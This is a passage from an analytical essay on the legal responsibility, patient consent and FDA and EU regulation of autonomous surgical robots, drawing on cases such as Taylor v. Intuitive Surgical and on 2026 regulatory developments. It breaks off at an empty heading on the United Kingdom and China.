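Matthias's hardest cases are machines that keep learning while in use. SRT-H learned from recordings before it operated, and a manufacturer could freeze such a network, test it and sell the same version to every hospital. Nobody has shown that surgery needs a machine that keeps learning in use, although Matthias thinks society cannot do without such machines. Some of the problem of assigning responsibility remains even with a frozen network, because engineers can test its behaviour but cannot easily determine the reasons for it.

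Another reply distinguishes blame from the duty to explain. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, discusses a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we expect him to explain what happened and apologise to the family. Giubilini adopts the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's idea that people must answer for harm when they helped to cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody would expect to be there had no such obligation, and so owes no apology.

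If a robot injures a patient, the surgeon who started it meets both conditions, so she owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. Someone may therefore have to answer for an injury even when no one is to blame. Giubilini considers only cases where a person makes the final decision, and he allows that a system which decides everything itself might be different. But even then, the surgeon chose to start the robot and could have stopped it, which seems enough for her to owe an explanation.

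### Sharing and assigning responsibility

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, are not satisfied when a doctor explains a decision only by saying that she used a tool with a better average than her own. She is assuming that the average is good enough, which may be exactly what the patient disputes. They propose that the parties involved take on responsibility together.

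Shared responsibility fits the facts, since the manufacturer, the hospital and the surgeon each control something different. But each can pass the responsibility to the others, and even if everyone accepts part of the blame, the patient's family might reasonably feel that nobody has answered for the mistake. A hospital can reduce this danger by writing down who is responsible for what before the first operation. The manufacturer would answer for how often the robot misidentifies anatomy, the hospital for training and for the rules on which patients are suitable, and the surgeon for choosing to use the robot on a particular patient and for supervising it. One named person would have to explain any injury to the family.

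Holding the person nearest the patient responsible for everything would be simpler but less fair. *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* reports the American Nurses Association's position that AI may assist nursing judgement but nurses remain accountable for the outcome. This gives patients someone to turn to, but a nurse who could not see why a device had changed a dose, or could not stop it in time, would be blamed for something she could not prevent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

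Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome, because some choices are tragic whatever is decided. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, letting a machine choose might spare a nurse years of guilt. But it might also make it easier for managers not to buy another bed, and somebody still has to choose the rule the machine follows.

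### Claims against the clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer

A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence generally has to show that the surgeon took less care than a competent surgeon would have, and that this caused the injury. Giubilini describes the English version, the Bolam test, under which courts consider whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what the defendant did. So few surgeons have supervised an autonomous robot that there is hardly any accepted practice to compare with. The first cases would probably depend on expert witnesses' opinions about how closely a careful surgeon should have watched the robot.

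*Explainability matters* (2025) points out that following the machine's recommendation looks legally safer for the clinician. A surgeon who overrides a robot and then injures the patient has to explain why she ignored it, while one who follows it can cite its recommendation. Surgeons already accept many wrong suggestions, and this apparent legal protection gives them another reason to do so.

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, and in many American states it also has a duty of its own to patients. The Washington Supreme Court recognised this duty in *Pedroza v. Bryant* (1984), partly to give hospitals a financial reason to make sure their doctors were competent. A hospital might breach this duty by buying an unsuitable robot or letting a surgeon use one after too little training. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* extends responsibility to the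 rest of the team, including the bedside assistant and the nurses who help set up and watch the robot.

Product liability covers injuries caused by defects in a product's design, in how the company made a particular unit, or in the warnings. Under strict liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* applies this to biased training data and to a developer that fails to warn users that its system is unvalidated for certain patients. A company that left abnormal anatomy out of its training data, as the SRT-H researchers did, should tell its customers.

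Strict liability also answers part of the worry about the responsibility gap, because it lets a patient receive money from a manufacturer that did nothing blameworthy. Lang and colleagues note that many ethicists reject the idea of a gap because it seems to leave injured patients with no claim to compensation. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways society already spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

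### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), a Washington State Supreme Court opinion, is the best-known American ruling on surgical robots and the duty to warn. It clearly bears on who must know a robot's risks, although the robot involved, a da Vinci, was not autonomous. According to the opinion, a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center in Washington used the robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate in September 2008. Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head-down. Taylor's body mass index was 39, he had had three lower abdominal operations, and the surgeon did not use the steep tilt because of his weight.

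Taylor's operation was the surgeon's first with the da Vinci without a supervisor. The hospital had allowed him to use it after two supervised operations, although experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 procedures to become confident with it. Taylor's rectum was torn, he suffered lasting disability, and he died about four years later. The doctors and the hospital settled. A jury then found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon.

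The Supreme Court threw out that verdict in February 2017 and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Manufacturers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who passes on what the patient needs to know. Owens reasoned that doctors do not act as intermediaries between a manufacturer and a hospital in this way. The hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot, and it cannot set sensible rules without knowing the risks. She compared this to an aircraft manufacturer giving the manual to the airline as well as to the pilots.

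The court also held that strict liability, not negligence, governs whether the warnings were adequate. But it allowed the jury to consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, meaning an intervening event that releases the manufacturer from liability.

In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, Miller (2017) calls the ruling an unwarranted expansion of the law. MoFo, a law firm sympathetic to manufacturers, considers it an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow. That prediction may be right, since the ruling interprets a Washington statute. But the court's reasoning would apply even more strongly to an autonomous robot than to the da Vinci, because a hospital cannot decide how many people should watch a robot without knowing how and how often it fails.

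### When FDA approval blocks a lawsuit

Some American manufacturers have a further defence. A 1976 federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the FDA's. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The US Supreme Court held that the FDA had set specific requirements for that catheter through premarket approval, its full review of high-risk devices. A state jury that found the design or warnings inadequate would in effect be adding to those requirements, so the 1976 law blocked the claims.

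Patients can usually sue the manufacturer of a device cleared under 510(k). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let a patient's claims over a failed pacemaker lead continue because the FDA had mainly checked whether the lead was equivalent to an older one. Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, for instance by departing from the approved design, and state law imposes a matching duty. Neither ruling protects a surgeon or hospital from a negligence claim.

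A robot that chooses which duct to cut may well need premarket approval from the FDA. An injured patient might then lose most claims against the manufacturer, while the surgeon could credibly argue that the robot made the decision. Supporters of limiting these claims argue that a jury sees only the injured patient, whereas the FDA also considers the many patients the device helped. This argument is fair for known risks, but less persuasive for rare faults discovered only after the robot is in general use.

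### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, will make claims over defective products easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, so two similar robots in the same hospital could fall under different laws.

The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs inside the robot or over a network. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from software or updates under its control. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of the product's ability to keep learning. This removes much of the legal gap that Matthias feared, because a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by showing that the robot developed the fault after the sale.

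The patient must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its records, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to disprove these presumptions. It can also generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict that defence. National law still governs claims against the surgeon.

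### A robot clips the wrong duct

Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder while a surgeon watches with a stop button within reach. The tissue is inflamed, and the robot clips the common bile duct, mistaking it for the cystic duct. The surgeon does not notice. Four days later the patient turns yellow because bile cannot drain, and she needs another operation. The manual requires surgeons to confirm the anatomy before each clip. The manufacturer's tests had shown more errors in inflamed tissue, and its trainers mentioned this to the surgeon but not to the hospital.

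The patient would sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer. She would argue that a careful surgeon would have stopped the robot, that the hospital should not have allowed its use on inflamed tissue, and that the manufacturer sold a robot that could not reliably tell one duct from another.

The surgeon would reply that the robot was authorised for sale, that the hospital had trained her to use it, and that other competent surgeons would have missed the error too. This defence is strong if the clip closed only one second after the robot chose the duct, but weak if the robot held the open clip around the wrong duct in plain view for 20 seconds. She would also have to explain why she did not confirm the anatomy, as the manual required.

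The hospital would say that it followed the manufacturer's training programme and that nobody told it about inflamed tissue. In Washington, *Taylor* would help the hospital shift some of the blame, because the manufacturer owed it a warning. The patient's lawyer would ask why the hospital bought a robot without asking for its error rates.

The manufacturer would cite the manual and argue that the surgeon's failure to check was a superseding cause. According to Owens, Washington courts have allowed that argument where the manufacturer gave a warning and did not foresee that the user would ignore it. Evidence that supervisors often miss errors could weaken this defense. If a company knew that surgeons overlooked half of its robot's mistakes in simulations, it would struggle to argue that it did not foresee the same failure in an operation. If the robot had premarket approval, the company would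 also argue that federal law blocked the claims about design and warnings.

In the European Union, if the robot had gone on the market after 9 December 2026, the patient could ask the court to order the company to disclose the robot's records. She would then have a good chance of proving a defect, without needing to prove carelessness. In any country, the outcome would depend heavily on the video and the robot's log of what it had detected and when. A hospital should therefore insist on keeping its own copy of both.

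### What the patient should know beforehand

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) recommends matching disclosure to patients to how much the AI matters, for instance whether it meaningfully influences a diagnosis or the choice of treatment. By that standard, a surgeon could leave out a program that adjusts the camera's brightness but should mention a robot that chooses where to place a surgical clip.

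Patients in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* compared disclosing the robot's role to telling them that a trainee will take part. The comparison is a good one because a trainee, like the robot and unlike ordinary instruments, may make choices during the operation. Ulrich and colleagues also favour disclosure as the default, though they concede that its effect on patients' trust is unknown.

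Before an autonomous step, the surgeon should explain what the robot will do without anyone steering it, who will watch, and how that person would take over. The patient should hear how many people have had the operation this way and what went wrong. If none of 200 patients had a duct injury, the surgeon should add that the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, five times the usual rate. The patient also needs to know the alternative, including how the surgeon's own results compare. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (2026) suggests asking patients to describe in their own words who does what, which is a sensible check because many already think robots do more than they do.

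The law requires less than this in most places. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that, since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. This rule may have little effect in the operating theatre, because an anaesthetised patient hardly interacts with a surgical robot. Italy goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

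A patient who consents to the robot's use accepts that a duct injury can happen despite proper care. This consent does not excuse anyone's negligence, such as a surgeon answering messages while the robot places clips.

### Refusing the robot, and emergencies

A patient who can make decisions may refuse an operation, and so may refuse to have a robot perform part of it. This does not entitle the patient to whatever alternative they prefer. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* says a refusal should be respected when there is a clinically reasonable alternative, and should not lead to worse care or an unjustified delay. For gallbladder removal today, that alternative is a surgeon operating by hand. If surgeons eventually lost that skill, patients could still refuse the robot, but there might be no one able to operate without it.

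A patient cannot change her mind under anaesthetic, so the consent discussion has to cover what happens if the robot stops. She should know whether the surgeon would finish through the same small incisions or might have to open the abdomen.

In an emergency, doctors in most countries may treat a patient who cannot decide if waiting for someone with authority to consent would risk death or serious harm and they know of no refusal. This permission covers treatment the patient needs immediately. It is easy to justify using an approved robot without consent when that is the only way to remove a clot from a stroke patient's brain in time, but the emergency does not justify it when a specialist is available and could do the procedure at least as well.

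An experimental robot would need separate permission. American rules allow some emergency research without consent, but only for life-threatening conditions where existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the patient stands to benefit directly. Researchers must consult the community and announce the study publicly before it begins. They must also tell the patient or family about it as soon as they can, and let them withdraw. If an autonomous robot treats someone in an emergency who had no chance to refuse, the hospital should likewise tell the patient afterwards what the robot did and who was supervising it.

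## Approval by regulators

Whether a robot counts as experimental depends on the device regulator. In the United States this is the FDA, which controls the sale of devices for an intended use but generally not the practice of medicine. The FDA explains in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for patients and clinicians, that it expects manufacturers to provide adequate training programmes but neither supervises nor accredits surgeons' training. It also describes a robotically assisted surgical device as "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control", a description that would not fit a machine that clipped a duct by itself.

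### A device for sale and a doctor's use of it

Once a device is on the market, a doctor may generally use it for purposes the FDA has not reviewed, because choosing a patient's treatment is medical practice. The manufacturer may not promote such off-label use. Surgeons used robots to perform mastectomies for cancer when the FDA had allowed no robot for that operation. The FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) warned that nobody had established whether this was safe and effective. The agency had also heard allegations that researchers were studying it without the required FDA oversight. A surgeon may use the robot to treat an individual patient but needs permission to enrol patients in a study of whether it works.

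On 15 December 2025, the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP, a single-incision surgical robot, for nipple-sparing mastectomy. A patient-safety group's petition, listed in Congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026), asks the agency to remove that use until there are long-term data on cancer. The concern has some basis, because the FDA relied on 30 days of follow-up when it cleared robots for other operations that cancer patients often have, such as prostate removal. That is long enough to detect bleeding or infection but not a returning tumour.

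Shapiro and Mullen (2021), who are manufacturers' lawyers, complain in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* that the FDA used to clear surgical robots as general tools but now clears them for specific operations, almost as if the robot were a treatment responsible for long-term results. The complaint is fair for a da Vinci, since the surgeon decides how much tissue to remove. It would be much weaker for a robot that chose where to cut, because the result would then depend partly on the robot's choices.

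Off-label use is also harder to defend when the function is autonomous. A surgeon who steers a robot through an operation it was not cleared for makes up for the missing evidence with their own judgement, but a network trained only on gallbladder operations has no comparable judgement for removing an appendix. A manufacturer could prevent off-label use by using software to restrict the function to the operation the FDA reviewed.

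### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple products such as bandages, Class II includes most surgical robots, and Class III includes devices such as replacement heart valves. The class largely determines which regulatory route a manufacturer takes.

Under 510(k), a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, the earlier device to which the manufacturer compares it. Its technology may differ only if the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness and the data show that the new device performs as well as the predicate. The FDA cleared the Senhance in 2017 by comparing it with an earlier da Vinci. A surgeon at a console moves the instruments in both systems, so the agency could ask the same questions about each.

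De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate. The FDA creates a category for each new type and sets "special controls", such as tests or warnings, that every device in the category must meet. The first device can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

Premarket approval applies to Class III devices. The manufacturer has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials. The FDA can attach conditions to its approval, as it did with Sedasys. Later changes that affect safety or effectiveness generally need FDA approval too.

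A manufacturer often needs to test the device on patients before it can apply by any of these routes. If the study poses a significant risk, the sponsor must obtain an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics committee. The FDA has 30 days to object. The exemption permits the study but not commercial sale. For very early designs, the FDA allows small feasibility studies, usually beginning with fewer than ten patients, in which engineers can modify the device during the study. The first human test of a robot like SRT-H would almost certainly need an exemption.

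The table gives the route that each of four autonomous functions would probably need. These are predictions, and the FDA could decide otherwise.

| Autonomous function | Probable route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the camera | 510(k) | The FDA has already cleared robots that do this, and the surgeon sees a poor view at once |
| Sewing along a line the surgeon has marked | De Novo | Tests of stitch spacing and leaks could control most of the risk |
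| Clipping and cutting a duct the surgeon has marked | De Novo or premarket approval | The surgeon identifies the duct, but the tissue can move afterwards and nobody can undo the cut |
| Identifying the duct, then clipping and cutting it | Premarket approval | The robot makes the most dangerous judgement in the operation |

A robot that identifies the duct would have trouble getting 510(k) clearance because the da Vinci does not identify anatomy. Whether the new robot can tell one duct from another is a new kind of question, and showing that its arms and instruments are similar to the da Vinci's would not settle it. The manufacturer could use the De Novo pathway only if special controls could make the risk acceptable.

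The FDA might require the surgeon to confirm the anatomy before each cut. The manufacturer would probably then argue that the robot is a moderate-risk device because it works under supervision. This argument depends on surgeons catching the robot's mistakes, but surgeons accepted about 60% of wrong suggestions in the experiment by Morais and colleagues. The manufacturer would need much better results with its own robot to use the easier approval route for moderate-risk devices.

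Manufacturers have not had to seek premarket approval just because a robot is autonomous. All three Level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues found had reached the market by less demanding routes, though these robots made only narrow decisions. The FDA's first decision on an autonomous robot that cuts soft tissue will also affect later products. If the FDA grants that robot De Novo status, the next company may only have to show that its own robot is equivalent.

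### A diagnosis without a clinician

The FDA has already allowed software to make a diagnostic decision that no clinician reviews. In April 2018 it granted De Novo status to IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's retinas with a particular camera. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without one having to look at the photographs first.

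The FDA reviewed a study of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of those who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. At these rates, if 1,000 patients took the test and 100 of them had more than mild disease, the software would refer 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer about 95 of the other 900, so just over half of all referrals would be unnecessary.

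Those errors were acceptable because they can usually be corrected later. A patient referred unnecessarily sees a specialist, who corrects the mistake. A missed case is worse, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient is due for another test in a year. Many patients with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, so the alternative was often no test.

The intended use excludes patients for whom these assumptions do not hold. The software is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It is not for people who have symptoms such as floaters or persistent vision loss, or who have had laser treatment or surgery on the retina. Pregnant patients are also excluded, because retinopathy can worsen quickly in pregnancy and a year would be too long to wait.

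IDx-DR shows that American device law does not require a clinician to approve every machine decision. It is a limited precedent for surgery because the software never treats anyone, but its developers' method is more useful. They chose a single question with a checkable answer, tested the product where people would use it, and accepted a list of patients it should not be used on. A company could do the same with software that judges the critical view of safety, excluding patients with severe inflammation until it had evidence about them.

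### The draft guidance of September 2026

In late September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of robotically assisted surgical devices should include in their applications. Medmarc, which insures device companies, describes it in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) as apparently the first formal guidance on the subject from the agency's device centre, more than 30 years after surgeons in Sacramento used a robot for a hip replacement.

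*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the main topics of the 50-page draft: the stability of the system, latency (the delay between the surgeon's movement and the instrument's), control of the instruments' motion and position, the surgeon's view, software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. Most of these concern whether the robot carries out the surgeon's movements accurately and safely.

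According to Medmarc, the guidance applies to teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and remotely operated ones, meaning those whose console is outside the operating room. The FDA adds that some of the recommendations may be relevant to these robots. The guidance also excludes catheters that help a doctor place or use devices inside the body. The stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding could therefore fall outside the guidance on all three grounds.

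The phrase "control or supervision" leaves some doubt about whether the guidance covers partly autonomous robots. If a surgeon marks a line on the bowel and watches the robot sew along it, the robot could be within scope because the surgeon is supervising, or outside it because the robot is moving autonomously. The same robot may be teleoperated for the rest of the operation. A manufacturer could follow the guidance for the arms, console and ordinary instruments, then discuss with the FDA what evidence the sewing function needs.

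Some of the recommendations would apply easily to an autonomous robot, which has to be sterile, secure against hackers and accurate in its movements, just as a da Vinci does. Others would need rethinking. Because no surgeon's hand guides the instrument, the delay that matters is the time between a surgeon pressing stop and the instrument coming to rest, rather than the latency between hand and instrument.

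The draft is not binding, and the FDA can change it after reading the public comments. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, make the draft consistent with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation. AdvaMed, the main American trade association for device companies, wrote on 23 November to ask for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance, according to Targeted News Service.

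The request for flexibility is reasonable for designs that the FDA did not foresee. A fixed list of tests written for consoles and wristed instruments could make a company measure things that hardly matter for its robot. Limits on cybersecurity requirements would be harder to justify for autonomous robots. A surgeon steering the instruments would probably notice if someone else began to move them, but one who is only watching expects them to move on their own and might take longer to realise that anything was wrong.

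Whether the FDA accepts simulated operations as evidence could matter even more to developers of autonomous robots. They need to show how a robot behaves with rare anatomy, and they could simulate a thousand crossed ducts and arteries much faster than they could find them in animals. But simulated tissue can differ from real tissue, so a robot that learns to do well in a simulator may not do well on a real liver. The FDA would need to decide how closely results in the simulator must match results on real tissue before simulated operations count as evidence.

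### The workshop on autonomous and remote robots

The FDA scheduled a separate public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots it had left out. *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invites manufacturers, regulatory specialists, healthcare providers, patients and the public to attend in person or online for six hours each day. The agency says it wants to learn about users' experience and exchange ideas that will help it weigh benefits against risks. According to a notice on the page, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" under Executive Order 14434.

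Medmarc lists the subjects as terminology, the main technical considerations, the probable benefits and risks, and considerations for future policy, including for robots still in development. Terminology matters because experts already put the same bone-milling arrangement at different levels of autonomy. Until the FDA defines "autonomous", a company cannot be sure whether the draft guidance covers its supervised suturing robot.

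It makes sense to discuss autonomous and remotely operated robots together because each kind may need the other's method of control as a fallback. If a surgeon is operating from another city and the connection fails with a clip half closed, the robot cannot always safely hold still, so it needs some autonomous behaviour. An autonomous robot in a small hospital may need a remote surgeon to take over.

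The FDA's record suggests that policy could take a long time. In July 2015, the agency held a workshop on surgeon-controlled robots. The FDA (2015) stated in its background paper that the paper did not establish policy or give the agency's formal views. FDAnews' *FDA Workshop Examines RASD Challenges, Opportunities* describes sessions on training, on connecting equipment from different makers, and on whether to clear robots as general tools or for specific operations. The draft guidance on those robots came out 11 years later.

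The FDA's next step may be quicker. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI and surgical robots are both among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. That could mean only finishing the September draft, which would still leave autonomous robots without their own guidance. Companies can apply without waiting for guidance and have the FDA judge each robot individually, as it judged IDx-DR.

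### Testing a device somewhat as examiners test clinicians

Besides its two-axis risk grid, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI makes a proposal about evidence. Engineers usually test software by checking its outputs on a representative set of inputs. A generative model can receive almost any input and may give different outputs to similar ones, so nobody can test every case. The agency says examiners face the same problem with clinicians, who "are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter" (quoted in Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, 2026).

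The FDA's release (2026) describes a two-stage "competency assessment". The first stage, benchmarking, takes place without patients. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says it would cover clinical knowledge, safe behaviour, communication and how well the device copes with new situations. Another legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) adds knowing when to refuse to answer, performing consistently across patient groups and, for more autonomous systems, planning and carrying out several steps safely.

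The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks that the device performs as intended in real or realistic conditions. The evidence could come from old patient records, from "shadow deployment" (running the device alongside normal care without acting on its output), from actors playing patients, or from clinicians judging the device's answers. The FDA could ask for a prospective study or a randomised trial where the risk justified it.

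For a robot that clips ducts, benchmarking might use several thousand recorded operations, including some in which the robot should stop. Clinical confirmation could begin in shadow mode and would have to end with supervised operations on patients. The FDA has not proposed these steps for surgical robots. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

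The closest products are in radiology. According to the second Mondaq commentary, in 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two systems that draft reports on chest X-rays, each of which a radiologist reviews. This status brings closer contact with reviewers but does not permit sale. The commentary also reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, wants the discussion to lead to formal guidance.

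The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, objects to the idea of general competence because, in its view, calling a system competent implies something like human ability. It wants the FDA to test the particular tasks a device is meant to perform, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs more urgent care, and to state where the device is unreliable.

The objection is strong, regardless of the Chamber's interest in lighter regulation. Examinations work for doctors partly because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can explain a rare drug interaction will also notice that a patient has stopped breathing, so the examiner doesn't need to check. A model may explain the interaction perfectly yet fail at something any student could do. A surgical robot's high score in anatomy would be weak evidence that it can find the cystic duct behind a layer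 of fat.

Lawyers disagree about whether the proposal needs new legislation. The commentary that quotes the FDA on clinicians concludes that it would require dramatic changes to the current system and almost certainly to the statute. The other Mondaq commentary stresses that the agency expects to keep its existing risk-based approach and is asking how to apply it. RAPS quotes the FDA as saying it intends to adapt the idea to the legal rules for devices.

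Whether benchmarking fits within existing law probably depends on how the FDA uses the test results. The law lets the FDA rely on a well-chosen sample of cases as evidence that a device is safe and effective for a stated use, and benchmarking could provide that evidence. A general licence to practise, which would let a device take on new tasks without a new review, would be much harder to fit within the law.

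Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This change could affect patients more directly. Monitoring is essential for finding rare faults, but it finds them only after patients have been harmed. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* (2026) reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025. If software used in all of them injured one patient in 10,000, it would harm about 310 people a year.

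The FDA's reporting system might also be slow to reveal such a fault. The agency receives reports of injuries and malfunctions from manufacturers, hospitals and patients, but warns that these can be incomplete, duplicated or wrong, and that it is often impossible to confirm from a report whether the device caused the harm. A registry of every operation would be much better, because it would include the operations that went well, which investigators need to calculate how often injuries and malfunctions occur. The FDA encourages registries for surgical robots but leaves it to researchers, professional societies and manufacturers to set them up.

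The Chamber also worries that if a small difference in a device's position on the grid brought a large difference in the evidence required, companies would design products to stay just inside the easier category. The maker of a surgical robot could do this easily by adding a "confirm" button, which might reclassify an autonomous action as supervised even if surgeons pressed the button without looking. The Chamber proposes that requirements rise gradually with risk. Publishing surgeons' catch rates would address the problem more directly.

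### Devices that change after approval

Regulators authorise a device in the form the manufacturer submits, but its software can change after approval. SAGES (2025) argues that current device classes suit products with fixed functions and are a poor fit for instruments that combine hardware, software and AI. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* (2026) reports that Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues want changes to licensing routes, device classes and monitoring for robots that keep learning after approval.

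In the United States, a manufacturer ordinarily needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. Minor repairs do not need one. Retraining a network that recognises ducts would usually count as significant, so a company that retrained it four times a year could face four reviews a year, and might leave a known weakness uncorrected to avoid them.

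A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer update a device without a new application for each change. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they could affect patients. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device. If it agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency's current guidance on plans for AI devices dates from 2025.

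A plan for updating a duct-clipping robot might allow the company to retrain its network on more inflamed gallbladders. The new version would have to make no more mistakes than the old one on a fixed set of recorded operations, and the company would have to withdraw it if injuries rose. The plan could not extend the robot's use to children or bowel surgery, since either would change the intended use.

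The test in the plan also has to be large enough. Suppose the old version picks the wrong duct in 3 of every 1,000 recordings and retraining accidentally raises this to 6. On 500 recordings, the company would expect 1.5 mistakes from the old version and 3 from the new one, and could easily miss the difference. It would need roughly 3,000 recordings to have about an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate had doubled. With a small test set, a company could follow every step the FDA had agreed to and still make its robot more dangerous.

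A robot that learned continuously in each hospital would be even harder to approve. After a month, a hundred hospitals could each have a different version, and results from one would no longer apply to the others. Collecting data from all the hospitals, retraining centrally and testing each new version before release would keep most of the benefit of continuous learning and give the FDA a fixed version to review.

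Some changes are outside the manufacturer's control. Many generative products are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and may alter. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA has asked for views on a voluntary file through which the model's developer could give FDA reviewers confidential information. Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product was safe. The second Mondaq commentary suggests that manufacturers write contracts requiring notice of any change to the model. Notice would not be enough for a surgical robot, whose manufacturer should also be able to keep using the version it tested until it has tested the new one.

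### The European Union

The EU has no central agency like the FDA for devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to assess devices. If the device passes, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. The da Vinci 5 received its European clearance through this system in September 2026.

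The EU regulation has four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Under one of its rules, a device that treats the patient belongs in Class III, the highest, if it also has a diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The regulation gives closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators as examples. A robot that identified the cystic duct and then cut it would arguably qualify too. Manufacturers of Class III devices generally have to carry out clinical investigations. The EU is clearer than the United States on this point because its rule is based on the machine's part in the decision rather than on comparison with an earlier device.

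The AI Act adds a second set of duties. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep automatic logs, and design the system for human oversight under Article 14. The notified body is meant to check compliance with both laws in a single assessment.

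The EU has postponed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A robot that goes on sale before then will generally be exempt until its manufacturer significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have some incentive to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

The two laws may also fit together differently by then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where its high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could instead write similar requirements into the device rules. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before the revision takes effect. The revision would spare manufacturers from proving much the same things under two laws. But the legal duty to design a surgical robot for effective human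 oversight would then depend on when and how fully the Commission wrote it into the device rules.

### The United Kingdom and China

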